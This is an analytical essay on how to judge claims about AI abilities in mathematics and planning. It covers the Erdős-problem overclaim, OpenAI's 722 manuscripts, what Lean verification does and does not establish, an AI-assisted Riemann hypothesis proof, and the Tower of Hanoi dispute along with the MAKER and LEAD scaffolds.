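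People also add with a patchwork of methods. Most adults know 7 + 5 by heart and might work out 98 + 47 by adding 100 and subtracting 2, and they make slips when they add long numbers in their heads. When accuracy matters, they can use a written method. In the studies by Nikankin, Wen and their colleagues, the models had to produce the answer directly, which is closer to mental arithmetic. These studies didn't measure how reliably a model adds when it writes out each column, so they shouldn't count against a claim about models that are allowed to do that.

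### Few abilities, mostly in small models

Researchers have traced only a few abilities in this detail, mostly in models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026. Board games and addition suit the method because the right answer is always clear and the researcher knows what to look for. Nobody can yet give a similar account of how a model writes a long proof. Even for addition, Nikankin and colleagues admit they sorted neurons by rules that people find natural, so they may have missed others. They also studied models that treat a number such as 226 as a single token, and a model that processes it digit by digit might work differently.

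Internal evidence can also disagree with behaviour. He, Nie and colleagues (2025) found this in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* when they compared the two for knowledge of grammar and meaning. Neither kind of evidence automatically overrules the other. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find a mechanism that contributes little to what a large network does, and then interpret it as a human ability.

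A mechanism that matters in one case may not operate in the next. Nikankin and colleagues located the parts responsible for arithmetic using only problems that the models had answered correctly. Those parts accounted for 96% of the smaller Llama's performance on such problems, but the figure does not cover the problems it got wrong. Millière and Buckner describe a clearer case, in which language models had a general mechanism for syllogisms, such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C", but other parts of the network could override it when the logical conclusion contradicted what the models had learned about the world.

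## New results that anyone can check

A reader can check a long proof written by a language model even though nobody can yet trace how the model wrote it. A new, checkable result is the strongest kind of counterexample to a claim about outcomes because it rules out most of the usual rival explanations.

A model can't have memorised a proof that did not exist when its training ended, and readers can check that the proof is valid without trusting the model's maker. Unreported failures don't matter either, because one valid proof establishes a theorem even after 299 failed attempts. Langley (2026) makes this point about proofs that software works as intended in *We have proof automation now*, arguing that once the statement is right, all that matters in theory is that a proof exists.

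Publishing selectively is harmless only if the check almost never passes a wrong proof. Suppose a company tries 4,000 problems, its model writes a convincing but wrong proof for 3,600 of them, and the human reviewers let through 1% of the wrong proofs. The company will publish 36 wrong proofs, and readers who see only the published papers won't know how likely each one is to be wrong. If the check practically never passes a wrong proof, readers can ignore the failed attempts.

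No check of a proof can show that the result is new, however, and in October 2025 an OpenAI executive got that part wrong.

### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom's website lists as open or solved. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote on October 12 that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". It had "solved" problem 339 by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke then posted that GPT-5 had done something similar for ten problems listed as open and made significant partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

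Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers containing the solutions, which he hadn't known about. The Decoder explains that "open" on his site means only that Bloom himself doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post.

Checking the mathematics would not have exposed the mistake, since nobody had said that the solutions were wrong. It took someone who knew what the website's labels meant. A model that is good at searching would find an old solution just as surely as one that is good at proving theorems, so finding these ten was no evidence of the second ability. (It was decent evidence of the first, which is useful, and Bubeck had described it correctly.)

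A result is new only if nobody has published it before, so one forgotten paper can refute a claim of novelty. People can only search thoroughly and keep records. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, started a public page that lists what AI tools have contributed to the Erdős problems and separates results found in the literature from new arguments. Over the following months, AI tools helped get about 100 problems marked as solved. Most of that help was still literature search, though in many cases the models combined known theorems into a solution.

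OpenAI was more careful in May 2026, when it announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows hardly faster than *n*. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company published the proof with supporting remarks from outside mathematicians, including Bloom. Specialists had also worked on this famous problem for 80 years and would very probably have known about an earlier disproof. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), a selection of further results on long-standing problems.

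### First Proof

Another way to keep a model from looking up the answer is to ask a question whose answer people have found but not published. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions from their own research. The eleven mathematicians knew the answers but had never shared them, and kept them encrypted while others tried the questions. They posted their solutions, with comments on each question, on February 13.

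Anyone could try the first batch of questions for a week, with any AI system and as much human help as they liked. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes this as an informal experiment in which the organisers enforced no rules and graded nothing. People who posted attempts could keep their failures to themselves, and an expert could have steered a model towards the answer or written the difficult part. A valid proof from that week was still new evidence, but readers needed a specialist to confirm that it was valid and had to trust the person who posted it about how much the machine had done.

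The organisers designed the second batch as a proper benchmark. They tested and graded four systems themselves, so they knew about every graded attempt, including the failures. The systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three scaffolds built around publicly available models by academic teams from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, UCLA, and Princeton. Ten problems are still very few for estimating a success rate. If a system solves five of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar problems runs from 19% to 81%.

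The First Proof design rules out memory of the answer about as well as any test can, and the companies don't choose the questions. It doesn't rule out a shortcut in the literature, like the 2011 paper that helped GPT-5.4 Pro with a FrontierMath problem. The questions may also be easier than open ones, because the people who wrote them already knew a proof existed. Someone who works on an open conjecture can't be sure it is true, or that a proof is within reach.

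### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems (about 234, or 6% of those tried) and solutions of special cases for another 27%. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which are often easier to check than general proofs.

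Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the average cost of a result at $100 to $1,000.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech and colleagues add that 14 others had needed repairs by October 10, which they consider normal for work at this level. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs in which a computer checks every step and so catches mistakes such as a sign error that spoils a proof. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean code.

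The roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no progress do matter for the manuscripts without code, because each was another chance for a wrong proof to go unnoticed. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this number, since companies that release demonstration videos seldom report how often their systems failed. It was less open about how the model worked, and released the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

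OpenAI also seems to have learned from the Erdős episode. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and set up procedures for revising and citing the papers. The company also promised better citations in future releases, which suggests that the citations in this one fell short. Some of the results may well turn out to be old or wrong. But one new theorem is enough to refute the claim that machines cannot solve open research problems, and more than a hundred would remain even if half of the claimed full solutions turned out to be old or wrong.

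### What a Lean check establishes

People who write mathematics in Lean can build on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says this library is the main reason he uses Lean.

An author writes the statement of a theorem as code, then writes a proof of it. Every step must follow by fixed rules from definitions, proven theorems, or axioms (statements accepted without proof). A program called the kernel checks the finished proof and rejects it if any step does not follow. If the kernel accepts the proof and works correctly, the conclusion follows from the axioms. The check establishes only that, but the result does not depend on whether the author was a professor or a language model, or on how many earlier attempts failed.

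Somebody still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is at least 3. The post's code looks like this theorem but uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement because it is grammatical, but would reject any proof of it.

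A misstatement does more harm when it makes the theorem easier, because then the proof succeeds. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny wrote seven tiny files that all compile, five of which seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the seven use misleading definitions or types. Their proofs are valid for what the symbols now mean, so every automated check accepts them, and only someone who reads the definitions will notice the problem. Two more add an axiom or leave a gap marked with a placeholder, and a Lean command that lists everything a theorem depends on exposes both tricks. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three standard axioms, so anything else on the list needs an explanation. Another file gets a false proof past the ordinary compiler by skipping the kernel, but fails when someone replays it through a kernel.

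Reading the statement can be a lot of work. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To be sure what the code proves, a reader has to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions. At the time of the Xena post, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it. A wrong entry in the list would probably make the theorem false, and nobody can prove a false theorem in Lean if the kernel works.

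Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise. "With Lean code" therefore does not always mean that a computer has checked the paper's main result.

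The kernel is software too, and can have faults that let a false proof through. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026), who created Lean, writes that AI agents have become very good at finding such faults, and links to two reports on them from August. He announced in October that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a false proof would have to get past all of them. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory has none. Another, con-ron, carries out the same checks in a different programming language, in case the software used to run con-leche has a fault.

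### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that every other zero has real part 1/2. It implies that the usual estimate of how many primes lie below a number *x* is off by hardly more than the square root of *x*.

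*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and that almost all of them are wrong. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper to read. It also covered the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are related to the zeta function.

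The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. The statement was easier to check than usual because Mathlib already contained a short formal version of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Alpöge and Claude did not have to write their own version, so they had no opportunity to make the problem easier.

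Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. To make sure it proved the right thing, volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to compare it with Alpöge's theorem. They then ran the exported proof through Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers that outsiders had written in other programming languages. The export was inert data, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered with these checks.

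In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The official kernel accepted every file. A second kernel, nanoda, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the results rest on. Rubinstein published the scripts so that others could repeat the checks.

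AI wrote some of the checkers. Claude built con-leche and wrote its proof of consistency under close human supervision, and Rubinstein ran his checks with Claude's help. The official kernel, nanoda and other independently written programs also accepted the proof. Their agreement matters because the proof and con-leche could share an error. For the proof to be wrong, all of these programs would have to make compatible mistakes.

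The original Riemann proof has 17 million lines, and checking a proof that long may take more than an ordinary computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. On November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of the Riemann proof with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein reports that it proves the same five theorems and that six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

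These checks establish that the theorem is true, but not who found the proof. It is implausible that a person secretly proved the Riemann hypothesis and credited Claude, since they would be giving up a million-dollar prize and a place in history to make a chatbot seem more capable. This argument doesn't rule out partial help, and the next section discusses how far Alpöge guided Claude.

### Solving problems and understanding them

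In September, before most of these results, Tao (2026) posted a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that language models could now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields", but objected to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would spend years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that large numbers of machine-made answers will cut this process short.

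"Proxy" could mean two things here. A sceptic about machines might say that proving theorems is a proxy for understanding them, and that Claude can prove a theorem without understanding it. The medallists were mainly concerned with what people understand, and with what happens to mathematics if proofs come without explanations. Their complaint would still apply if Claude understood its proof perfectly but nobody else did.

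The Riemann proof illustrates their point. When the Lean community certified it, mathematicians could be certain that the hypothesis was true, but most could not yet explain why, and there was no readable account. Rubinstein wrote a guide with the help of three AI systems, but its second version, dated November 22, was 265 pages long and still unfinished. It derived the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduced that inequality to thirteen other statements without fully proving any of them.

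Not everyone agrees that understanding is the main goal. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who want to understand in order to solve problems. He didn't want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. They value a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for itself, not as a proxy for something else. Gowers also leads a group that has tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. He concedes that language models can now "clearly do it" without insights from that research, which took away one of the group's main motives.

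Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind raised a different objection in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), published a week after the declaration. He argues that what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed. Mathematicians accept the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, though no individual can fully absorb it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a proof must fit into one person's head, but it doesn't address the medallists' worry that nobody will explain the new proofs. Explaining them takes years of work by people whose careers depend on getting credit for it. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as mathematicians have given it for new proofs.

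People have needed deep insight to solve famous problems, but that doesn't show that Claude needed it, just as people's use of common sense on the Winograd sentences didn't show that programs needed it. A better test of Claude's understanding would be an oral examination like the one Turing imagined. The Davenport-Heilbronn function resembles the zeta function in important ways but has zeros in the wrong places. An examiner could ask Claude exactly where its proof would fail for that function. A good answer would be evidence of understanding that no Lean check can provide, at least until such answers are common on the web.

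### Which claims fall

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) offers a template for claims about what AI can do in mathematics, with blanks for details people tend to leave vague, such as the tools, the cost, the amount of human supervision, the fields, and how often and how well the AI succeeds. A single new proof refutes only claims that AI cannot succeed no matter how the blanks are filled in.

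The Riemann proof refutes the claim that "no machine can prove a theorem that has defeated mathematicians". It also refutes the claim that language models can only repeat what is in their training data, if "repeat" has its ordinary meaning. The proof uses published theorems, but so does nearly every proof by a person. A critic who says that the model merely combined known results would therefore have to say which combinations count as original before the next proof appears. Few experts defend the old claims about proving theorems. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, worry a good deal about hasty use of AI, but they write that it has become "remarkably good at proving theorems".

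Claims that specify their conditions can survive these results. "No machine can do this without an expert's guidance" survives the work on the Riemann hypothesis, because an expert worked with Claude. The single-prompt results in OpenAI's release count against that claim, but readers must rely on the company's account of what it typed. "Machines cannot be relied on to solve open problems" also survives a success rate of 9%, though that rate would be exceptional for a mathematician working on someone else's list of open problems.

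People also chose all the problems. Riemann and Erdős posed theirs long before machines could work on them, and the First Proof questions came from the research of the mathematicians who posed them. None of these results shows whether a machine can find a question that mathematicians would want to work on for the next century. A computer can't check that, because there is no formal statement of what makes a question worth asking.

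## Separating the machine's part from people and tools

A machine that proves a theorem or solves a puzzle may have had help from a calculator, a scaffold that caught its mistakes, or an expert who told it which idea to try. Whether that help matters depends on what the impossibility claim is about. In 2025, researchers argued over a children's puzzle partly because they had not agreed on what the claim was about.

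### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disc at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 discs take at least 31, 8 take at least 255 and 10 take at least 1,023.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) describes how researchers at Apple gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to list every move themselves, and the researchers collected 25 answers per model for each size of puzzle. Claude was nearly perfect with 5 discs, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 discs and fell to almost zero beyond that. With 8 discs, the first error came at around move 40 of 255. As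 the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning.

Occasional slips at a constant rate can't fully explain the collapse, so errors must have become more frequent as the puzzle grew. A model that got 1 move in 40 wrong at random would finish the 255 moves only about once in 640 tries, which would look like a collapse. But it would also fail more than half the time with 5 discs, where Claude hardly ever failed.

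Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test was at fault. The models had to print very long lists, and one had cut its list short "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen instead asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program to print the solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. He reported very high accuracy. He also noticed that another of Apple's puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river, has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. The researchers had marked the models wrong for failing to solve these versions.

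In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 discs but kept their conclusion. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens and mostly stayed well below that. By Lawsen's own estimate, a move takes about 10 tokens, so a list that went wrong at move 40 was only about 400 tokens long at that point. The researchers also reran DeepSeek-R1 with no randomness in its choice of tokens, to check whether the failures were bad luck, and it collapsed one disc sooner. On the use of programs, they compared the models to a student who complains about integrating by hand when software can do it, although the teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands.

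### How reliable was the comment?

Lawsen's first argument about output limits mistakenly assumed that a model would write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would have put the limit at about 7 discs, close to where the models failed. After readers pointed out the mistake, he calculated in a corrected version that 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 discs, and argued instead that the models had stopped before running out of tokens. That may be true of some long lists, but it doesn't explain a wrong move near the start.

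The experiment with programs is also weak evidence. Lawsen did not report the number of trials and admitted that he could not afford enough. Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise, so a model could do it from memory. Success was likely whether or not the models could plan, so by the likelihood ratio in the first section, the result hardly favours either view. The experiment does show that a model can have a correct method available and still fail to carry it out by hand.

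The Decoder reported that Lawsen called the comment a joke full of errors. In a post quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), he wrote that he meant it as obvious satire and realised he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that real conference submissions were often about as good. The comment was still right that the river puzzle has no solution, which anyone can check.

The comment is a case of disputed credit. According to Lawsen, Claude Opus did most of the writing, while he had the main idea, ran the experiments and spotted the impossible puzzle. Many readers blamed Claude for the comment's mistakes. Lawsen says that a person who reviewed the draft suggested the wrong assumption about repeated lists, and that Claude's draft did not contain it. Readers could not have worked this out from the published text.

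### Removing the limits

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation about output length directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and began each new prompt from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently with about 8 discs or more, in ten trials per size. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and struggled even with 4 discs. The copies mostly made legal moves but kept looping without making progress.

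In the river puzzle, by contrast, Gemini could take 100 pairs across in a boat for four once the researchers used only solvable versions. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, a much shorter problem with very few solutions, so the number of moves was a poor measure of difficulty. The models Apple tested had failed with only three pairs, so not all reasoning models shared that failure.

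Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, also spared the models from tracking the discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 made each move by calling a tool, which blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. The models collapsed with fewer discs than when writing the whole solution at once, and often got stuck in loops. The paper repeats Lawsen's uncorrected estimate of the output needed, but no answer in the experiment was cut short. The researchers ran each test only once, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain.

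These results count against output length as the main cause, but they don't prove that the models couldn't work out the next move. Every prompt in Su and colleagues' experiment contained the full history of moves, which could distract a model or encourage it to repeat itself. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that earlier research also reported limits that mattered less in practice, and advises against broad conclusions about what language models can never do. Five months after Apple's paper, another group got a language model to solve a far larger tower by leaving the history out of its prompts.

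### MAKER and a million moves

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disc puzzle with a system called MAKER, which made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model that does not reason at length before it answers.

MAKER gives each move to a separate call to the model. The prompt contains the solution strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model must return the next move and the position after it. In one standard strategy for an even number of discs, the player moves the smallest disc one peg to the right, or from the last peg back to the first, and then makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc. The player alternates these two kinds of move until the tower is finished, so each step requires remembering only the last move.

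Each step is easy, but a million of them leave no room for mistakes. If a model gets 99.9% of moves right, its chance of getting all 1,048,575 right is about 1 in 10^456. MAKER therefore asks the same question several times and accepts an answer only when it has k more votes than any other. If a single vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case, then

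P(the right answer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

With p at 99.9% and a lead of two votes, the chance of a perfect solution is about 35%. A lead of three votes raises it to about 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, so the run took more than three million calls.

The formula assumes that the model's mistakes are independent. If a prompt confuses the model in the same way every time, the wrong answer can win the vote. To reduce this risk, MAKER discards any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. About 10% of the answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of the shorter ones. Long answers were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The main benefit was fewer steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

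Voting makes things worse when the model is usually wrong. If the model gets a step right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a right answer to about 23%. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports steps that the model usually gets wrong in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which rows of red and blue checkers have to swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini often lost count of a long row of identical checkers and left one out. With separate calls and voting, it solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers of each colour but only 16% with 12. So MAKER succeeded partly because its puzzle had no step that the model usually got wrong.

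### What did MAKER refute?

The result refutes the claim that a system built from language models must go wrong within a few hundred dependent steps. It doesn't refute the claim that a language model can't write out the 10-disc solution in a single answer, because MAKER didn't test this. It also doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini can plan. People supplied the strategy (although it was the one models most often suggest on their own), decided that a step would be one move, and used steps with known answers to choose the model and the number of votes.

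One could still argue that GPT-4.1 mini solved the puzzle. It chose every move and worked out every position, while the other software passed on the positions, counted votes and discarded answers for their length or format. None of this required a way to tell whether a move was right. The teacher in Apple's comparison would take away a student's calculator but probably not the paper, and MAKER's stored positions are more like paper. The voting is harder to fit into the comparison. A student may check her work three times, but an examiner would object if she wrote one line in each of a million sittings and somebody else put the lines together.

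In The Decoder's article on Apple's study, the researcher Lawrence Chan asked why anyone should judge a language model by itself when even ordinary chatbots come with tools. He is right for someone deciding whether to use a system, since that person will have the tools too. But Apple's researchers wanted to know whether the models could follow a procedure themselves, which can't be shown by having a program follow it for them.

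### Help from people

A person's help can be harder to detect than a tool's. Independent checks, including Rubinstein's, confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude found, but the code would be the same whoever had the ideas. To learn who had them, readers must rely mainly on Alpöge's account in the accompanying note.

Alpöge had prepared for the problem since he was a student. He wrote that he pointed Claude toward combining two ideas from a simplified version of the problem and guided it to the right comparable case. After that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His main example is a step in an argument about primes up to a number X, where Claude suggested applying a construction called a theta lift about √X times in a row. He admitted that he knew little about some of the mathematics involved and had not yet mastered the whole argument.

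Alpöge works for Anthropic, which benefits if people admire Claude. But a mathematician also has a strong reason to claim credit for a famous proof, and crediting Claude reduces his own share. His account is therefore fairly good evidence that Claude contributed essential steps. It is also good evidence that Claude did not do it alone, since he describes choosing the direction. The note's rough timeline is not an independent record, because Claude compiled it.

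Anthropic described a different division of labour for an earlier result about the zeta function, from August 2026. The result was a by-product of a request about the Riemann hypothesis. Claude offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then studied the work, and another employee helped Claude formalize it in Lean. By this account, much of the expert help came after the discovery, so that help could not have supplied the idea.

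Most of the results in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts reportedly came from a single prompt, so nobody could have steered the model halfway through, although the prompt could have contained a useful idea.

The elliptic-curve records of 2026 raise the question of who deserves credit for a method. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Given two points on the curve with coordinates that are fractions or whole numbers, a simple rule produces a third. The curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent points needed to generate all the others in this way. Until August 2026 the record was a curve of rank at least 29, and the previous advance had taken people 18 years, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #273*, submitted on August 20, has rank at least 30, and *curve #302*, submitted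 three days later, has rank at least 31. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* (2026) credits Claude with beating the record in days. Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) credits the next record to Noam Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li.

Each of these entries lists the points, so anyone with suitable software can check that they lie on the curve and are independent. The entries don't describe how anyone found the points. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, the AI-assisted searches used a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006. The records therefore refute the claim that AI cannot help to find a curve that beats the human record, but they are not evidence that AI can invent such a technique. Yet the technique had been available for twenty years, so it can't have been enough by itself. The difference may have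 been Claude's skill in using it, or just more computing and effort. To find out, someone would have to give the same technique and computers to good programmers who work without AI.

### Matching the counterexample to the claim

The claim "no S can do X", where S is a kind of machine, is false only if some S does X. If an S does X with help from H, a person or tool, the result refutes "no S can do X, even with H". It refutes the original claim only if that claim allowed the help, or if the S would have succeeded without it.

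A claim about "a system that uses only language models to choose its moves" covers MAKER, but a claim about "a language model writing a single answer" does not. Lawsen's programs could refute "no language model can describe how to solve the Tower of Hanoi" but not "no language model can carry out the moves". If the claim is that no machine can contribute an essential idea to a major theorem, Alpöge's help doesn't disqualify the demonstration, because the claim isn't limited to machines working alone.

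A failed test must also match the claim it is used to support. Apple's experiments support a claim about certain reasoning models without tools. They provide little evidence about a system that can run a program, just as an accountant's poor mental arithmetic is no reason to expect mistakes in her spreadsheets.

Under this rule, critics can't add restrictions after the result. Someone who objects afterward that the system used a calculator is making a new claim, as when people change a definition to avoid refutation, a move Popper criticized.

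### Evidence about who did what

A full transcript is the most direct evidence of human help. It should include the failed sessions and everything the person typed, even remarks with no mathematical content. The horse Clever Hans could tap out the right number because people unknowingly showed him when to stop. A mathematician who says "try something else" nine times and "go on" the tenth has likewise told the model which approach to keep. A model with a 10% chance of picking a promising approach on each attempt has a 65% chance of finding at least one in ten attempts, but may need the expert to recognise it.

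Even a complete transcript doesn't show whether the model needed the help. Researchers can test this by repeating the run with one part removed. Pushkin and Abbé did this with LEAD, a system they built to get past the steps where voting fails. When the votes on a step disagree, LEAD prompts the model to write out eight moves instead of one (lookahead). It starts some of these attempts one move earlier and discards any that contradict the move already made (filtering). It then combines the votes from both starting points (aggregation). The table gives the share of 50 runs that solved Checkers Jumping, with the number of checkers of each colour.

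| Version of LEAD | o4-mini, 12 | o4-mini, 13 | GPT-5.2, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 56% | 76% | 100% |
| Without lookahead | 32% | 28% | 32% |
| Without filtering | 64% | 52% | 80% |
| Without aggregation | 4% | 0% | 60% |

With 13 checkers, o4-mini never succeeded without aggregation, so aggregation was necessary, or nearly so. But the drops in score can't be read as each part's share of the credit, because the parts depend on each other. Removing lookahead lowered the score by 48 points, removing filtering by 24 and removing aggregation by 76, which adds up to 148 points, though the full system scored only 76. Each part's importance also depends on the model, since GPT-5.2 could often manage without aggregation but seldom without lookahead. Small differences may be due to chance. With 12 checkers, o4-mini did slightly better without filtering, but chance could easily produce that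 8-point gap in 50 runs.

The complete system also used far more computing. For o4-mini with 13 checkers, it used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for separate calls with ordinary voting. A sceptic could say that any method would improve with that much extra computing. Pushkin and Abbé answer that more votes would not have helped, because the model kept making the same mistake on the hardest steps.

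Researchers can also keep the scaffold and change the model. If a much weaker model does equally well, the scaffold or the task deserves more of the credit. Meyerson and colleagues found that some small models made about as few errors per move as more advanced reasoning models, so MAKER's result is no evidence that GPT-4.1 mini is unusually capable. MAKER still needed a model that was right most of the time, and UNIFORM, the imaginary model that prints random tokens, would have failed however many votes it cast. In LEAD, GPT-5.2 solved every 13-checker puzzle and o4-mini solved 76%, so the choice of model mattered there.

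The same comparison could work for human guidance. Someone could give Alpöge's suggestions to a weaker model, or give Claude the original problem without them. In either case, the model would need to have been trained before the proof came out and have no access to the web. A similar test for Cursor's browser would have the agents build it without the existing open-source components. If they succeeded, critics could no longer attribute the result to those components.

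## Repeated trials and records of use

A critic can accept that a machine did X without help and still deny that it can do X, because it failed on the next three attempts. The critic means a general ability, which requires dependable success, so any test must first set how often the machine has to succeed. Researchers use two measures of repeated success, and the same machine can score very high on one and very low on the other.

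Pass^k is the chance that all of k attempts succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. A film-maker choosing the best of many takes cares about pass@k. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

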